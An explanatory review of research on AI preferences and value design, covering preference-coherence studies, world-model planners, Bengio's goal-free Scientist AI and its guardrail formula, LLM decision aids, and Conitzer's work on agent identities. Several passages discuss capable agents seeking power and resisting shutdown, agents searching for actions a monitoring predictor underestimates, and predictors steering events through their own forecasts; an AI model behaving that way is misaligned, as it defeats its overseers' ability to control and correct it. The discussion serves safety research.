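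*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) varied the outcomes rather than the wording of the question. It took 100 of the descriptions, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did this across all seven versions in only 41% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in 54%. With reasoning, the figures rose to 59% and 74%. The test is strict, because one small dip in how often a better version is chosen fails the whole series. If each of the six steps had an independent 10% chance of a dip, only 53% of series would pass. The low pass rates therefore don't show that the choices are close to random. However, the smaller model's higher scores count against the claim that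 coherence simply grows with size.

The fitted utilities may not affect anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Entries written for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2% of the time against entries for one it had ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance.

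The models could have done better work, since their entries won 76.8% of comparisons when they were directly encouraged to try hard. They did worse when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Consequences can therefore affect a model's work, but the ranking from the forced choices did not predict how. People often give sincere opinions about outcomes they would make no effort to bring about, and the forced choices may record something similar.

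Other comparisons find gaps between what models say and what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in dedicated preference questions than in strategic games. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), utilities inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. Hypothetical choices may not be a fair test either. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier experiment, in which the models had no reason to think their choices were real.

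Developers also use language models to estimate customers' preferences, for example by asking how much a customer would pay for an item. If a customer would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' estimates against rules of this kind and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the estimates. A shopping assistant that relies on such estimates could buy different lamps for the same customer, depending on which question its developer chose to ask.

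## AI designs that keep prediction apart from goals

Preference training puts prediction and values into the same network, which makes it hard to change one without disturbing the other. Some researchers instead design systems that keep the two in separate components.

| Design | What the system learns | What people supply | What joins them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World-model planner | What happens after each action | A cost for each predicted result | A search for the cheapest series of actions |
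| Scientist AI with a guardrail | How probable statements about the world are | Harms to avoid and how much extra risk to accept | Software that withholds answers or blocks actions |
| Language-model decision aid | How likely each state is | A goal or a set of utilities | An expected-utility calculation |

### Planning with a learned world model

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design in which a world model predicts the results of actions and a separate cost module scores them, with lower scores for better results. Designers write one part of the cost module, and training cannot change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the fixed part's future scores. The system simulates different sequences of actions, adds up the predicted scores for each and carries out the sequence with the lowest total.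 In principle, a developer could give the system a new goal by rewriting the cost module, without retraining the world model.

LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion but describes current models as brittle.

Recent robotics research uses a simpler version, in which the goal is a photograph of the desired result. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), an encoder turns the photograph and the camera's current view into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise an image. The planner tries many action sequences in the world model and looks for the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's. The robot performs the first action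 of that sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

The basic cost is the average squared difference between the two embeddings over 256 patches of the image. Nobody has to decide what matters in the photograph, but the formula decides anyway, by counting every patch equally. Suppose a cup in the wrong place changes 8 patches by 1 each. Moving it to the right place would leave the robot's arm in view, and the arm's shadow would change 200 patches by 0.3 each. The squared differences add up to 8 × 1² = 8 if the robot does nothing and 200 × 0.3² = 18 if it moves the cup, so the planner leaves the cup where it is. (The figures are invented.)

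*Progress-JEPA* (2026) identifies a related problem with models trained to predict what comes next over short periods. A planner needs to rank futures by their progress towards the goal, but the usual default is to rank them by the distance between their embeddings and the goal's. By that measure, a robot separated from its target by a glass wall might seem very close to success when it still has a long way to go.

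A better predictor may not solve this. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) compares two ways of training a world model to predict robot movements. Two seconds ahead, the two models predicted about equally well, with errors of 0.40 and 0.42, compared with 0.70 for copying the last frame. However, they yielded different costs for planning.

Developers can also learn the cost from data. *Learning Latent Goal Costs* keeps the encoder and world model fixed. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) also uses a frozen world model, over which it combines two measures of success. In *Traj-LeWM* (2026), however, the learned cost also shapes the encoder that the world model relies on. This resembles preference embedding and carries a similar risk that the encoder will drop details that matter only for other goals.

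Even with a perfect cost function, a planner that picks the plan with the best predicted result tends to pick one the model has overrated. Suppose 1,000 plans are all truly worth 0, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 3.2. Some planners therefore penalise plans whose results the model is unsure about, and someone must decide how large the penalty should be.

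### Scientist AI

LeCun's system would still pursue goals, although people would write them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system without goals, called Scientist AI. It would generate theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. They worry that a highly capable agent would seek power and resist being switched off, since both are useful for almost any goal. They think current training encourages these aims by teaching models to imitate and please people. They suggest using Scientist AI to help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and make research on more capable AI safer.

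*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training could avoid this. First, software would separate facts in the training data from claims people made. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company said so on a certain date, and the predictor would have to work out from all the evidence whether the product is safe. Bengio and colleagues state what this software must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

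Second, training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers could train it to predict those effects, but they could not select a version because its answers had led to better results. They also could not select the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, since a version might score well by making its own forecasts come true.

Bengio and colleagues call this requirement consequence invariance and illustrate it with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor's published forecasts affect which way the marker moves. If nothing in training distinguishes left from right, any pull towards the point three steps right of the middle must come with an equal pull towards the point three steps left of it. The predictor therefore cannot steer the marker to either point from everywhere on the line. It could still steer the marker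 to the middle, because swapping left and right leaves the middle in the same place. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. Consider all the randomly initialised predictors with roughly the same training loss, and let *R* be the largest share of them that is dangerous at any level of loss. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

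P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If at most one in a billion predictors is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and harming 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors often share a cause. If there were a 1% chance that the predictor had learned to treat gradual manipulation as harmless, the chance of all 10,000 errors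 could be about 1%.

Researchers could look for dangerous predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it. In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presented the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026).

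### The values in the guardrail

A system that only estimates probabilities cannot decide which answers are too dangerous to release. In the 2026 design, people describe a harmful event in ordinary language, such as the system reducing their ability to shut it down. Software then asks the predictor for the probability of that event if it releases an answer (*p*₁) and if it withholds the answer (*p*₀). It withholds the answer when

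log(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − log(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) ≥ α,

where people choose the threshold α.

This formula contains a value judgment of its own. Suppose α is 1. If an answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left-hand side is 2.3 and the software withholds it. If another answer raises the chance from 10% to 10.9%, the left-hand side is 0.1 and the software releases it. Both answers add nine harmful events per 1,000 cases, so a rule based on expected loss would treat them as equally harmful.

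The formula also leaves out the benefits of an answer and assumes that withholding it is the safe choice. That assumption fails if a doctor needs the answer to treat someone in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

Small risks can accumulate too. If α is 0.1 and each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09, the software releases them all. If the increases simply add up, they raise a 0.1% chance of harm to about 8%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use, but developers would still have to work out how to divide it among individual answers.

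The same predictor could check an agent that someone else built. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch, where the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before the agent may proceed. Checking an agent is harder than checking the predictor's own answers, because a capable agent may search for actions whose dangers the predictor underestimates, just as a planner finds the errors in its world model. The 2026 safety argument does not cover deliberately misleading inputs or agents built on top of the predictor.

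### Decision aids that calculate the best option

A language model can also supply the forecasts for an ordinary expected-utility calculation. In *DeLLMa* (2024), the user provides a goal, a list of possible actions and background information. The language model lists the unknown facts that could affect the goal and estimates their probabilities. It then assigns a utility to each combination of an action and a possible state of those facts, based on the user's goal. The software calculates each action's expected utility and recommends the action with the highest.

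The researchers tested the method on choosing crops and shares, and reported accuracy up to 40% higher than that of competing methods. The aim in these tests was to make money, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method captures goals that are harder to measure.

Even a financial goal can leave the utilities unspecified. Suppose a grower asks for the most profitable crop, and the decision aid estimates a 45% chance of high prices. The profits are invented.

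| Crop | High prices (45%) | Low prices (55%) | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strawberries | $100,000 | −$20,000 | $34,000 |
| Apples | $40,000 | $20,000 | $29,000 |

An aid that follows the request literally recommends strawberries. But a grower who might lose the farm after a bad year could count the $20,000 loss as seriously as a $100,000 one. Strawberries would then be worth 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 = −10, and apples would be the better choice. The recommendation switches to apples once the grower counts the loss as equivalent to more than about $29,000. The aid can therefore work without a complete utility function. It can use one of the methods for eliciting values to determine whether the grower considers the loss worse than that, and show how the answer affects the recommendation.

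A system can also learn the user's values during the conversation. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Linlu Qiu and colleagues had models recommend flights to simulated travellers over five rounds. After each round, the model learned which of three flights the traveller preferred. Most models improved little after the first round. The researchers then trained models to imitate a program that kept a probability for each possible set of preferences and updated those probabilities after every choice. These models did much better, and some of the improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping. However, the simulated travellers had fixed preferences, which real customers may not have.

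In both designs, the user should be able to see and correct the utilities. If the language model fills them in without showing the user, any inconsistencies in its judgments, such as the conflicting price estimates that Ford and colleagues found, carry over into the calculation.

### Pressure towards agency

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents, meaning systems that act, will outcompete systems limited to giving advice. A person has to read and carry out an advisory system's recommendations, which is slow and expensive. Branwen also argued that agents will become better at prediction, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time.

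In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues replied to the second point by arguing that researchers can use predictions to design experiments without training an agent. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would identify the right theory 90% of the time and another 60%. A predictor can estimate these figures, and a short program can choose the first experiment. The goal of reducing doubt as much as possible is then written in the program, where people can inspect it. LawZero describes a similar arrangement, in which one component generates ideas and a neutral one evaluates them.

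This does not answer Branwen's economic argument. A company that lets a system run experiments without waiting for approval may still get results sooner than a more cautious competitor. Bengio and colleagues report that the leading AI companies are concentrating on agents, as one would expect from Branwen's argument. They partly accept this in proposing to use Scientist AI as a check, since it would be useful even if companies continued to build agents.

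A second objection is that predicting people requires predicting how they pursue their goals. A language model that accurately continues a fraudster's emails will write convincing fraudulent emails, even if its only aim is prediction. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system would explain what people write instead of imitating it. A user could ask the system whether a claim in an email is true, and the answer need not resemble anything the fraudster would say.

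That works only if the system can distinguish questions about what is true from questions about what people would say. Outside mathematics and science, most training data consists of claims, so the system would rarely observe the truth directly. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the difference because a single fact can explain many separate claims, but they say this assumption needs testing. They also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which an audit could miss.

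Honest answers can also become part of an agent. If someone asks how likely each of 1,000 messages is to persuade a guard to open a door, then sends the most promising one, the person and predictor together are pursuing a goal. A program that grades chess moves becomes a player once somebody connects it to a board. The separation still has some value because the goal is in the code or the person that selects the message, but it does not stop that person from choosing a harmful goal.

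### When nobody can write the whole utility function

LeCun's cost module and the grower's table both require someone to describe what matters. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that it seems impossible to define morally acceptable behaviour formally without listing every case. They compared the problem to writing laws, where people with enough to gain will find loopholes.

Scientist AI requires less of people, who need to describe only the harms to avoid. The 2026 paper also argues that this description does not have to be perfect, because it is not used to train the predictor. This argument is reasonable when the predictor only answers questions, since its training does not reward it for finding loopholes. It is weaker when the guardrail checks an agent that could gain from finding them. The paper says that a definition of harm able to withstand pressure from such an agent would arguably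 already solve the alignment problem.

In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) points out that people could not rank every alternative even if they agreed about values. A self-driving car may meet more situations than anyone could list, and the number of ways to match kidney donors with patients grows exponentially. Designers therefore have to simplify. They might assume that the value of saving two patients is the sum of the values of saving each, and ask people only how different types of patient compare.

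### Choosing beliefs and identities

Conitzer argues that designers must also decide where one agent ends and another begins. A carmaker may update all its self-driving cars together, using data from the whole fleet, so the fleet could count as a single agent. But an owner may expect the car to put its passengers first and keep their location private. Conitzer cites an argument that selling such "selfish" cars could save more lives overall, if people would refuse to buy any other kind and the cars are safer than human drivers. Until designers decide what counts as one agent, it is unclear whose utility function each car should maximise.

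The boundaries can change the best action. Suppose two cars of the same make meet on a narrow road. If both drive defensively, each gets 3 points. If both drive aggressively, each gets 1. If only one is aggressive, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A car that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does. But both cars run the same program and will drive the same way, so the designers are choosing between 3 points each and 1 point each.

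Designers may even have to choose how a system forms its beliefs. Conitzer imagines a car whose software takes part only in emergencies and keeps no record of them. Half of all drivers are careful and have one emergency, and the other half are careless and have two. In an emergency, the software could put the probability that the driver is careful at one half, because 500 of every 1,000 drivers are careful, or at one third, because careful drivers have only 500 of the 1,500 emergencies. The first figure is calibrated when counting drivers, and the second when counting emergencies.

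Suppose that taking control gains 1 point with a careless driver and loses 1.5 with a careful one. Taking control in every emergency gains 1,000 points and loses 750, so the software should do it. A program that sets the probability of a careful driver at one third will take control, since ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1.5 is positive. A program that sets it at one half will not, since ½ × 1 − ½ × 1.5 is negative, unless it also takes into account that it will make the same choice in a careless driver's other emergency. The gain with a careless driver is then 2, and ½ × 2 − ½ × 1.5 is positive.

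The right probability therefore depends on the decision rule that will use it. Conitzer suggests that designers may not need to settle which belief is correct, as long as they pair the one they choose with a suitable rule. However, some rules that work in simple cases can lead an agent in other cases to accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Designers could also skip the probabilities and compare whole strategies, as in the calculation for all 1,000 drivers. Conitzer still favours separating beliefs from decisions in complex environments, partly because researchers already have good tools for each.
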